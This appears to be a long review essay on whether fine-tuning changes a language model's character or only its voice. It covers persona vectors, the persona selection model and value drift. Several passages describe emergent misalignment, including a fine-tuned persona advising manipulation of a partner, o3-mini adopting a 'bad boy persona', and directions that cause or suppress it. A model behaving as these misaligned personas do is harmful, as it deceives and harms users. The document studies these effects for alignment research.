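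It is less clear why introspection helped so much. Maiya and colleagues speculate that it teaches nuances of character beyond the original list. But it also added about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million in the distillation stage, so the models may simply have benefited from more practice. Some of the added training used ten-turn conversations, while each distillation example was a single message and reply. Practice with longer conversations would help on a test in which the model joins at the second turn, even if the transcripts contained no self-reflection. Training on the same quantity of ordinary conversations in character would separate these explanations.

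Maiya and colleagues also asked a judge which of two in-character replies was more coherent. It preferred the fully trained Llama and Qwen models to their prompted versions about nine times in ten, but the fully trained Gemma only 56.5% of the time, perhaps because Gemma's prompted replies were already less exaggerated than those of the other models. The researchers see coherence as a sign that the traits are better integrated. But the judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had written the replies that the models were trained to imitate, and it may have preferred text that resembled its own.

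### Why a persistent manner is not yet a character

These tests don't show whether a model has learned more than a way of speaking. A model that had thoroughly learned a sarcastic style and nothing else would stay sarcastic when told to respond naturally, and the classifier would still recognise it. Similarly, someone with a strong Glasgow accent will probably keep it if a stranger asks them to talk normally, since that is how they normally talk, but the stranger couldn't infer their politics from it.

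The comparison with prompting is also weaker evidence than it seems. When the trait list is in the prompt, an instruction to drop the role contradicts it, and the model has to follow one or the other. Fine-tuning removes this conflict because the trait list is no longer in the prompt. The fine-tuned model's better score shows that the persona is now part of its default behaviour, as the researchers claim, but not whether that persona consists of phrases or values.

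Maiya and colleagues are fairly restrained about this. They write that character training changes "manner" over "content", and they deliberately prioritise manner in their evaluations. For example, when asked which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, the original Llama chose Leonardo da Vinci, Frida Kahlo, Albert Einstein, Virginia Woolf and Nelson Mandela. The remorseful model apologised for presuming to choose, then invited Leonardo, Kahlo, Einstein, Marie Curie and Martin Luther King. Three of the five guests were the same, but the apologies alone would identify the persona. Lambert concedes that the classifier method "needs more investment", but points out that there were no existing evaluations to use instead.

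The preference test doesn't depend on the style classifier, but perhaps only a dozen of its 144 words, such as "ethical", "protective" and "progressive", could name a value. A model that learned to talk gently would probably also avoid talking arrogantly, so traits of manner can change together without changing what the model would advise. The agreement among the three models therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning changes a connected set of traits, which is only part of the second view.

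### Personas that should decide differently

The flourishing, loving and misaligned personas are a better place to look for a change of values, though their lists differ in how much they concern conduct. The loving list is mostly about tone, calling for warm language and a calm, patient conversational style. When a user wrote that their grandfather was dying, the original Llama offered sympathy and seven numbered suggestions, including palliative care and a memory book. The loving model offered sympathy and asked what memories the user treasured most. Fine-tuning changed the kind of help offered as well as the vocabulary, but comforting someone this way is compatible with almost any moral view.

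The flourishing list contains rules that bear on decisions, such as reading requests charitably and speaking hard truths. A user asked how to convince a doctor that they did not need an MRI scan. The original Llama took this as a request to deceive the doctor and refused in one sentence. The flourishing model advised against skipping the scan, asked whether the user was worried about cost, discomfort or radiation, and offered to discuss alternatives. It decided to help where the original had refused, as the rule about charitable reading recommends.

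The misaligned model's advice changed most. When asked how to assert control in a relationship after many arguments, the original model recommended clear boundaries, compromise and respect. The misaligned model, in the tone of a sympathetic counsellor, recommended making the partner feel guilty and withholding affection until they complied. Markers of style cannot account for this, because the persona's list calls for an agreeable manner and the change was in the advice itself. The persona's lower scores on factual benchmarks also fit this pattern, since its list includes giving plausible but misleading information.

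So low-rank adapters can teach 8B models more than a manner of speaking. But the example doesn't fully support the second view, because the teacher's replies already showed the misaligned persona giving bad advice on money, health and personal problems. The student could learn that conduct directly, without inferring it from a voice or a description. These are also all single replies that the researchers picked to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often the trained models decide differently.

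*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, offers more systematic evidence by testing the released Qwen adapters for all 11 personas on moral dilemmas. In each trial, two models answer the same dilemma, and a third judges which answer better fits a given trait list. Only the judge receives the list, and it isn't told which models wrote the answers. The judgments are combined into an Elo-like score, in which a 120-point increase means a doubling of a model's share of the judges' trust.

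On average, training on a persona raised the score on that persona's own list by 156 points. Sycophancy rose most, by 241. The misaligned persona gained 115, so bad advice was not confined to a few chosen examples. But the flourishing persona, which the preprint calls "goodness", gained only 15, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training on any other persona, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. If a model acquired a whole good character from a list about kindness, one would expect its goodness score to rise too.

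The sarcastic adapter scored 140 points above the original Qwen on the misaligned list, higher than the adapter trained to be misaligned. This looks like strong support for the second view. The sarcastic list includes mockery and backhanded compliments but no wish to harm anyone, so training on a style may have produced malice as well. The judges may instead have mistaken mockery for malice. Putting the sarcastic list in the original Qwen's prompt did not raise the misalignment score in the same way, because the judges found that model's irony too theatrical to count as harmful. They were evidently responding to tone even when scoring for harm, which makes it hard to tell how far the sarcastic adapter's advice had changed.

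A further experiment combined three adapters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with three prompts containing the same lists. When the judges scored the nine combinations for lovingness, the choice of adapter explained 95% of the variation and the prompt 5%. For misalignment, the prompt explained 57%, and the loving prompt removed most of the misaligned adapter's bad behaviour. The original training may explain the difference, since a loving prompt is consistent with that training and a misaligned prompt conflicts with it.

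This is more direct evidence than the accent analogy that a robust persona need not be a deep one. The loving persona was very hard to dislodge, although its list of traits is mainly about manner. The misaligned persona changed the advice the model gave, yet another prompt could largely undo it. A persona's resistance to contrary instructions is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's values have changed.

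### Learning an author's outlook

The personas so far came from short lists that researchers made up. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a real person's work instead, and claimed that an adapter can learn an author's outlook as well as his style. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 638 essays by Lu Xun, the Chinese writer and social critic. The model first learned to continue the essays, along with versions rewritten in the third person ("Lu Xun points out that..."). They then trained it on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about his views, answering open questions as Lu Xun, and rewriting neutral sentences in his style.

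Their method, CharLoRA, is a rank-64 variant of the low-rank adapter. It uses one matrix $A$ for all three tasks and a separate $B$ for each, so that $A$ can capture what the tasks have in common. Wang and colleagues expect this to include Lu Xun's themes and habits of thought.

The fine-tuned model answered 88.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 78.7% for the original Qwen. On the open questions, another model scored how well the answers matched Lu Xun's ideas on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score rose from 2.83 to 3.21. The style score for the same answers rose only from 2.82 to 2.89. Style improved greatly only in the rewriting task, where the proportion of matches rose from 46% to 94%. If fine-tuning taught style more readily than content, we would expect the style score on the open questions to rise more than the content score.

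But the test questions came from the same essays the model was trained on. One question was why Chinese literature had not progressed, and the correct option, that there had been no real revolution, is the explanation in the essay. A model could answer by recalling what Lu Xun wrote, much as a student can give Marx's view of wages without being a Marxist. The third-person versions of the essays are well suited to teaching this kind of knowledge. Wang and colleagues have shown that the adapter learned many of Lu Xun's opinions, including some that the original model got wrong. To show that it learned his outlook, they would need to leave the essays on some subject out of training and then test the model on that subject.

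### Choices without a voice

A trait with few characteristic words avoids much of this difficulty. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) chose such a trait, risk aversion, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote 12 first-person trait lists, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then used adapters to train two mid-sized models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and two larger ones, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They did not test any small models.

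The lists also state how risk-averse the model should be. Its satisfaction with $x$ dollars is $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. For a coin flip that pays \$100 or nothing, the sure payment that would be equally attractive is

$$-100\,\ln\!\left(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\right) \approx 38,$$

or about \$38. A model with this character should take a certain \$40 over the coin flip. It should still prefer a 75% chance of \$600 to a certain \$5, so refusing every gamble would be a mistake.

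During training, the student replied to 960 open-ended situations on subjects such as personal finance and charitable grants. A frozen copy of the same model, with the list in its prompt, computed a probability for each token of the reply, and the student learned to match those probabilities. The main test used situations that offered two options with numerical probabilities, a format the researchers had left out of training. The model has to pick one of the options, so its wording can't make a wrong choice correct.

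After training, both Gemma models chose almost as their prompted teachers did. The Qwen models started from a higher level but improved much less, which agrees with Lambert's remark about Qwen and with its low F1 scores. Model family mattered more than size. Dhoot and colleagues also compared the method with direct training on correct answers to such questions. They then changed the questions, for example by hiding the decision in a longer piece of work or replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46% to 57% for the models trained on answers. With Gemma, the models trained on answers did as well or better. The Qwen figures come from the most successful of 12 trait lists, so a developer with only one list should expect lower accuracy.

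This is the clearest evidence here that a trait list can change decisions, even in formats left out of the training. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended. This suggests that related dispositions change together, as the second view predicts. However, in the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to gambles with computing time but more weakly to decisions about human lives or a user's money. When the researchers set gambles close to the point of indifference, Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious every time, despite the instruction in its trait list not to be timid.

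## The case that fine-tuning selects a character the model already knows

The risk-averse models in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment also came to prefer immediate rewards, although nobody had tried to teach them that. The third view is that such untaught traits come from pretraining. The text a model first learns from describes many real people and fictional characters, and certain traits tend to occur together in them. Fine-tuning on one trait makes a character with that trait the model's default, so the model also takes on the character's other traits. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes these characters as "bundles of traits which are correlated in pretraining data".

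Like the second view, this one predicts that voice, stated values and decisions will change together. It also holds that the new values come from similar characters in the pretraining text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a cynic's forum posts, none of which mention charity. The model may become less willing to recommend giving money away if the cynics in its pretraining text were mostly stingy, or more willing if they were mostly generous.

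### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail, though they credit the idea to earlier writers. They argue that a language model can't predict text well without some model of the people in it. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation requires some grasp of what he wants and how he would treat a friend.

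The persona selection model, stated formally, consists of four claims. Pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the assistant. Each fine-tuning example then acts as evidence, making characters who would have given that reply more probable and the others less so. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further. Finally, the assistant's character largely determines how the finished system behaves.

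An example with invented numbers shows how little evidence this might take. A model starts out almost certain that the assistant is careful, and is then trained on wrong replies to medical questions.

| Assistant's character | Probability before training | Chance of giving a wrong answer | Probability after one wrong answer | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.03% |
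| Careless | 2% | 20% | 40.1% | 24.2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 50.2% | 75.7% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer, then rescaled so the column adds up to 100%. A malicious character would also give bad financial advice and might want power over people, so the model's answers change on subjects that weren't in the data. This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment.

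They give a similar explanation for inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad replies but change the user's messages to ask for them. Models trained on insecure code that the user requested do not become broadly misaligned. All three characters in the table would probably give a wrong answer if someone asked for one, so the answer is little evidence of which character is speaking. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to write insecure code on request, and nobody requests it in the test. But that doesn't explain why unrequested insecure code has such broad effects.

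Another of their examples, from work by Betley and colleagues, bears more directly on the difference between a voice and a character. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. If fine-tuning taught only a manner of speaking, the model should have learned some old words and kept its modern facts. On the third view, the old names are evidence that the speaker lives in the 19th century. The example concerns beliefs about the world more than values, but it shows that training on vocabulary alone can change other behavior too.

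Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning works exactly like the calculation in the table. They accept that a model can also learn new abilities in fine-tuning, fall out of character, or simulate a character badly. The last possibility makes their view hard to refute, because almost any odd behaviour could be explained as a bad simulation. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct, they suggested that the model was trying and failing to simulate a plausible assistant. Many of their examples come from large commercial models, and they leave open how far the view depends on scale. A small model might select the right character but simulate it badly.

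### Measuring a character inside the model

Evidence from a model's activations is more specific. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on replies that show a trait, $\bar h_{+}$, and on replies that do not, $\bar h_{-}$:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this method to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The researchers generated 2,400 replies with each kind of prompt, used a judge to check that the prompts had worked, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in the replies.

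Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how fine-tuning can move a model along such a vector. Suppose sarcastic replies have an average activation of $(5, 2)$ and sincere ones $(1, -1)$. The persona vector for sarcasm is the difference between them, $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction $\mu = (0.8, 0.6)$.

Before fine-tuning, the model's average activation on ordinary questions is $(1, 1)$. Afterwards it is $(4, 2)$, a shift of $(3, 1)$. To find how much of that shift lies along the sarcasm direction, multiply matching coordinates and add:

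$$3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3.$$

The model has moved 3 of the 5 units that separate sincere from sarcastic replies. The rest of the shift, 1 unit at right angles to the vector, may concern something else, such as the subject of the training data. A different dataset might have moved the model to $(-0.5, 3)$. That shift is 2.5 units long, but its component along the sarcasm direction is $-1.5 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6 = 0$, so we would not expect the model to become more sarcastic.

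Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 and found them for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that adding one of these vectors to a model's activations produced the corresponding behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all shift a model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues infer that fine-tuning, like prompting, picks out a character the model can already play. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to monitor models for drift and to filter out training data likely to induce a trait. Both uses depend on a shift along the vector predicting a change in behaviour.

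*The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists in the base models, before any assistant training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Assistant training therefore appears to build on something the base model already represented.

### Emergent misalignment from the inside

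In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which characters emergent misalignment involves. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model of undisclosed size, on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a trait in advance. This second network breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, so the directions would reflect what the model had learned before it became an assistant.

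The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions. Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

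Activity along this direction also predicted misalignment. In the fields tested, it increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. In datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad, the activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Real training therefore took far more bad examples than the table of invented numbers, where two wrong answers were enough to all but rule out a careful assistant.

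Several of the other nine directions involve sarcasm, and one of them is most active on long satirical passages of terrible advice. This may help explain why, in *Side Effects of Character Training*, a sarcastic Qwen adapter scored higher for misalignment than an adapter trained to be misaligned. If a model learned sarcasm and terrible advice from the same texts, training it on one may bring out the other. Wang and colleagues' grader put satirical answers in a separate category, so it was less likely to mislabel mockery as malicious. But Wang and colleagues studied a different model, and the connection is a guess.

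Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned, even though rewards carry little information. The model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning before answering. The researchers suggest that this misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as one would expect if the original assistant character were still available to select.

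Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on three mid-sized models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and on the larger Gemma 3 27B. They trained rank-32 adapters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and others on sound advice in the same fields. They compared the two to exclude changes that came only from the subject matter. Models trained on the harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and those trained on the sound advice did so less than 0.5% of the time. In all four models, activity rose along directions for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to free the assistant from its rules, and fell along directions for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

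Soligo and colleagues reached a related result in 2025 without autoencoders. According to Vetter and colleagues, they found that the directions for emergent misalignment converge across different kinds of fine-tuning data, which fits the idea that different datasets select similar characters. But the smallest model Vetter and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, so their results do not show whether small models contain the same directions.

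Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful directions, and found recurring stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from this content reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. If villains from pretraining lie behind emergent misalignment, the documents might have been expected to cause it too.

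The persona selection model can explain this, because a story about a villain is evidence of how villains behave, not of how the assistant behaves. But Vetter and colleagues point out that the question-and-answer format and the phrasing of machine-written text could also be causes, and the persona selection model gives no reason to expect phrasing to matter. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains on a character's biography may get a weaker persona than one who trains on replies in which the assistant speaks as that character.

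### Steering a trait and learning it

Steering experiments show that a direction can produce a trait, but they do not establish that fine-tuning produced it through the same mechanism, since different mechanisms could produce the same trait.

Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters. The size of a direction's increase after fine-tuning did not correlate with how well steering along it caused misalignment in any of their four models. Most of the 200 directions that increased most had no apparent connection with alignment. The researchers read descriptions of these directions and picked about 30 plausible candidates per model. Only a fifth of the candidates could induce misalignment, though directions drawn at random from the same 200 almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after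 fine-tuning. This shows that the direction can strongly affect the model's answers, but not how much fine-tuning relied on it.

Subtracting a direction from a fine-tuned model is a better test, because it starts from what the model has learned. One direction reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1%, but the directions that had been best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it across the three fields.

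Strengthening the directions that fine-tuning had weakened, such as those for the assistant's identity, worked about as well as subtracting the harmful ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that many directions of this kind can restore good behaviour but do little to cause bad behaviour. It proposes that some directions drive misalignment while others protect against it. Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by weakening the old assistant, without putting a complete new character in its place. A model trained on a cynic's posts could lose some of its usual helpfulness without gaining any of the cynic's convictions.

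Another problem is that persona vectors capture vocabulary as well as attitude. A sarcasm vector, for example, is averaged over the tokens of replies full of sarcastic phrases. A shift along it may only mean that the model now writes sarcastically, which is all that happens under the first view. This objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' result with 5% bad data, because the activity rose before the answers showed any misalignment. A more decisive experiment would prevent activations from changing along the direction during training and check whether the model still learned the trait.

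### Persona updates as rank-one amplifiers

A theoretical result appears to connect steering with training. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state that training a persona changes an activation $h$ by approximately

$$\Delta h = c\,\langle h, \mu\rangle\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\langle h, \mu\rangle$ is the component of $h$ along $\mu$. The error is at most a small fraction of the length of $h$. They call such an update a rank-one amplifier. It has rank one because every change is a multiple of the same vector, as with a rank-1 adapter, and it amplifies because the change is proportional to how much of the trait is already there.

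In the two-dimensional example, the activation $(1, 1)$ has a component of 1.4 along the sarcasm direction. With $c = 2$, the update adds $2.8\mu$, or $(2.24, 1.68)$. An activation of $(-3, 4)$ has no component along that direction, so it is unchanged. An activation of $(-1, -1)$ has a component of $-1.4$, so the update pushes it further from sarcasm. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in all three cases.

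If fine-tuning worked this way, it would explain why a small adapter can change a whole character. But the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that, for small changes in the activations, the strength of a trait rises in proportion to movement along $\mu$, with an error no larger than a constant times the square of the change. The second is that what Ma and colleagues call a well-trained persona adaptation changes activations by $c\langle h, \mu\rangle\mu$ plus a small remainder, with the largest weight changes in a subset of rows that line up with $\mu$. The second assumption therefore already contains the formula in the conclusion, and the result does not show that SFT or DPO produces an update of this form.

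Ma and colleagues measured personality in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied the wording of the prompts. Scores based on activations varied much less than questionnaire scores. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation across rewordings was 2.5 points for the activation-based score and 12.8 for a 120-item questionnaire. This is some evidence that a trait has a stable direction in a model's activations. But the experiments involved no fine-tuning, so they do not show that fine-tuning selects a character the model already knows.

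The formula is still useful as a hypothesis. Researchers could record a model's activations on many prompts before and after fine-tuning, then check whether the differences are parallel to $\mu$ and grow with the original activation's component along $\mu$. One reason to doubt this is that the formula would make a model less sarcastic if its activations started with a negative component along $\mu$, yet developers regularly train models to show traits they originally lacked.

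### Familiar and unfamiliar characters

The third view makes two predictions about adapters. The first is that a low rank should be enough for a familiar character, because the adapter only has to select the character, not store it. Choosing one character from a million takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million, and even a rank-1 adapter has far more capacity than that. Vetter and colleagues note that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. But these results do little to distinguish the three views, because a manner of speaking might also need only a few directions.

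The other, more distinctive prediction is that training should fail on an unfamiliar character, or teach the model to imitate it only superficially. The model might reproduce the right phrases on familiar prompts but make a better-known character's decisions elsewhere. Marks and colleagues give examples of traits that rarely appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or lacking a lasting memory. They recommend writing stories about AI systems with these traits and adding them to the training text before fine-tuning. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found in 2026 that including more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems in pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, while more descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

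A small trial in *Persona Cartography* comes close to testing this prediction. The researchers applied their method, a version of Maiya and colleagues' character training, to talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1930. At first the method did not work at all. The trait lists began with phrases like "I am an AI assistant", and the idea of an AI assistant did not appear in talkie's training text. The researchers then rewrote the trait definitions, prompts and teacher's instructions in period language. They changed the assistant to "a correspondent of the year 1928", and a question about missing deadlines at work to one about failing to meet time limits in one's employment.

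After the rewriting, some adapters worked. One was meant to make the model less conscientious. When the researchers asked how to resist going back to a distracting habit, the original talkie's advice was to find a strong counter-attraction. With the adapter at 1.5 times its normal strength, the model's reply expressed a strong dislike of being disturbed and a high regard for comfort. Other adapters did not produce the intended trait, and talkie's replies were less coherent than those of modern models.

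This trial is weak evidence for the third view. Training failed when the character was an AI assistant and partly succeeded when it was a letter-writer from 1928, but Talkie had trouble with modern English in general. Even without an adapter, it responded to a question about meeting a deadline by advising calm reflection on death, although the question was in period language. The attempt with the AI assistant may have failed because the model could not understand the training text, whatever character the text described.

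The researchers also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The traits themselves were familiar, since novels from before 1930 have plenty of disorganised and impulsive people. A better experiment would give talkie two trait lists in equally good period English, one for a type that appears often in its training books, such as a strict clergyman, and one for a type that never appears in them. If the same training taught the first character but not the second, difficulty with modern language could not explain the difference.

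## Whether stated values change

The three views make different predictions about how a fine-tuned model will describe its values. If fine-tuning teaches only a manner of speaking, the model should answer a values questionnaire much as it did before. Its answers should move towards the new character's if fine-tuning changes the whole character or selects one the model had already learned.

These predictions differ only when the persona data leaves values out. Suppose a developer trains a model on a grandmother's letters, and in thirty of them she writes that family matters more than money. If the model then ranks family above money on a questionnaire, it may be repeating her sentences, which all three views allow. But if the letters were about the weather and her health, and the model still ranked family above money, it must have inferred something about the kind of person who writes such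 letters. So it matters in every experiment whether the training text stated the persona's values or only conveyed the persona's voice.

### Training on survey answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained models on survey answers, which express values in almost no personal style. The five worst-matched groups were all American for Bielik-11B, a mid-sized Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model.

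Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Bielik and Qwen by asking how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They kept every question about religion out of the training data, so any change in the answers would have to come from training on other subjects. Each training example described a group, asked a question about politics, economics, social norms or family, and gave the group's most common answer. Bielik was trained on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003, both with rank-16 adapters. The researchers then asked each model about God 100 times for each of their 63 personas.

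The table shows how the distance between the models' answers and the human answers changed. A negative number means the model moved closer to the people it was imitating.

| Personas | Bielik-11B, trained on American answers | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

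(For Qwen, "other Americans" means all the American personas, and for Bielik, "other Chinese" means all the Chinese ones.)

Bielik improved on all five of its target groups. The average normalised distance fell from 0.34 to 0.28, a drop of about half a step on the ten-point scale. Before training, it answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, although 37% of the real group chose 10. After training, its answers were higher.

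The improvement may have been small partly because of the training target. Americans rated the importance of God at 6.7 on average, but their most common answer was 10. A model that always answered 10 would be 3.3 points from that average, a normalised distance of 0.37. So an adapter that learned to give the most common American answer to every question would do slightly worse on this measure than Bielik did before training.

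Bielik's adapter may have learned little more than to pick higher numbers. Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as evidence that the adapter learned transferable cultural patterns, but the results for Chinese personas make this doubtful. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, and Bielik had correctly given low answers when playing them. After training on American answers, it gave higher ones, and for Chinese men over 65 with little education the distance more than tripled. As the researchers acknowledge, the adapter raised answers for nearly everyone. That brought Bielik closer to Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, and further from the Chinese.

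Training on survey answers alone changed Bielik's answers about a subject that was not in the training data. A rank-16 adapter can therefore shift a model's stated values without teaching it a persona's speaking style.

Qwen's result is harder to interpret because Czolgowski and Iyasele describe its answers as moving up in one place and describe the adapter as pushing them down in another. The distances suggest that the answers moved up, since lower answers would have brought the model closer to the Chinese groups. So a small model trained on the opinions of a secular population seems to have become more religious when playing members of that population. The change on the five target groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that a 4B model may lack the capacity for this kind of training, but Qwen also had different target groups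 from Bielik and started much further from them.

Both models also had the persona's description in the prompt during the test, so the experiment measured how well they portrayed an American or a Chinese respondent, not whether they had adopted that person's values.

### Training on personal essays

Personal essays show a writer's voice clearly but may mention values only in passing. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) used 2,467 essays whose writers had a high or low label on each Big Five trait. They fine-tuned two small models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B), two mid-sized ones (Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For supervised fine-tuning on the open models, they used rank-8 adapters. The prompt listed a writer's five labels, and the model learned to produce that writer's essay.

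In a second version, the researchers added about half the items of a personality questionnaire to the prompt, answered to match the writer's labels. Comparing the two versions tests what explicit self-descriptions add to text that mostly conveys a voice, although the descriptions concern traits more than values.

Rajput and colleagues asked each model to answer a questionnaire as a person with one of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. They worded the request three ways, for answers given as a number, a phrase or a letter. When the answers were numbers, models trained by SFT on essays alone matched all five traits for one or two of the 32 profiles, and adding the questionnaire items to the training data made no consistent difference. Guessing would match one profile, and Gemma 7B without this training matched three.

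Requiring all five traits to be right is a strict standard. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match the whole profile about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 = 0.078$). The results don't rule out some success on individual traits, and Rajput and colleagues report single-trait scores close to those of earlier work.

The essays may be part of the problem. A few hundred words about someone's week may not contain enough information to identify their personality, let alone their values. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 predicted high extraversion for one writer who had scored low on it. The writer described going out and said they "had a blast", but most of the surrounding text was about being unable to go out.

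Rajput and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made the questionnaire answers less variable, and conclude that it made the models more reliable to test. For Llama 3.2 3B, the variance under the three wordings fell from 1.65–1.88 to 1.40–1.44. Training with the questionnaire items gave values of 1.30–1.42. They do not report the mean answers, so it is unclear whether these moved towards the intended personalities.

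But these figures measure variance across the 32 personality profiles within each wording, and some of that variance is desirable. On a question about being talkative, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would answer 5 for the sixteen extraverts and 1 for the sixteen introverts, which gives a variance of 4. Answers chosen at random from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2, and a model that always answered 3 would have none. A fall from about 1.8 to 1.4 could mean that the model had become either less random or less responsive to the personality in the prompt. To show that fine-tuning made answers more robust to rewording, the researchers would have to compare each profile's answers across wordings.

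The essays experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to write in a person's voice without also stating that person's traits. Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration once, and they trained a single adapter to write as all 32 types of person. A model fine-tuned on one person's essays, with no profile in the prompt, might give different results.

### Opinions in ordinary training data

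Developers may also change a model's stated values without meaning to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), training all the weights rather than adapters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supporting, neutral or opposing. Free-text replies avoid some of the artificiality of a questionnaire, but the researchers still asked directly for an opinion.

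For SFT, Bhatia and colleagues used two popular instruction-following datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its replies on the tested topics were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its replies on those topics were supportive. The models soon took on the same tendencies. When the 3B Llama model trained on WildChat, the average probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral reply rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive reply rose by 0.15.

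This suggests that SFT readily changes stated opinions, even in small models, but it is less clear that the models learned values. Alpaca's replies were supportive across the tested topics, which Bhatia and colleagues connect with the agreeable tone of synthetic data. Supporting whatever the user mentions is closer to a conversational style than to a political outlook. The neutrality learned from WildChat may likewise be a habit of setting out both sides.

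Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on preference data. In two standard datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually took similar positions and differed mostly in length, tone or style. Training on these datasets changed the models' opinions little. With one of them, UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13 under any of three training methods.

On climate change, however, reinforcement learning with a learned reward (PPO) raised support by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a frozen reference model, raised it by 0.27. Both increases are larger than the effect of Alpaca on support for immigration in the 3B Llama model, although Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall changes as minimal. Neutral replies became less common by almost the same amounts. Perhaps the models learned a more direct style, which changed the opinions they expressed because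 direct answers about climate change tend to take a side.

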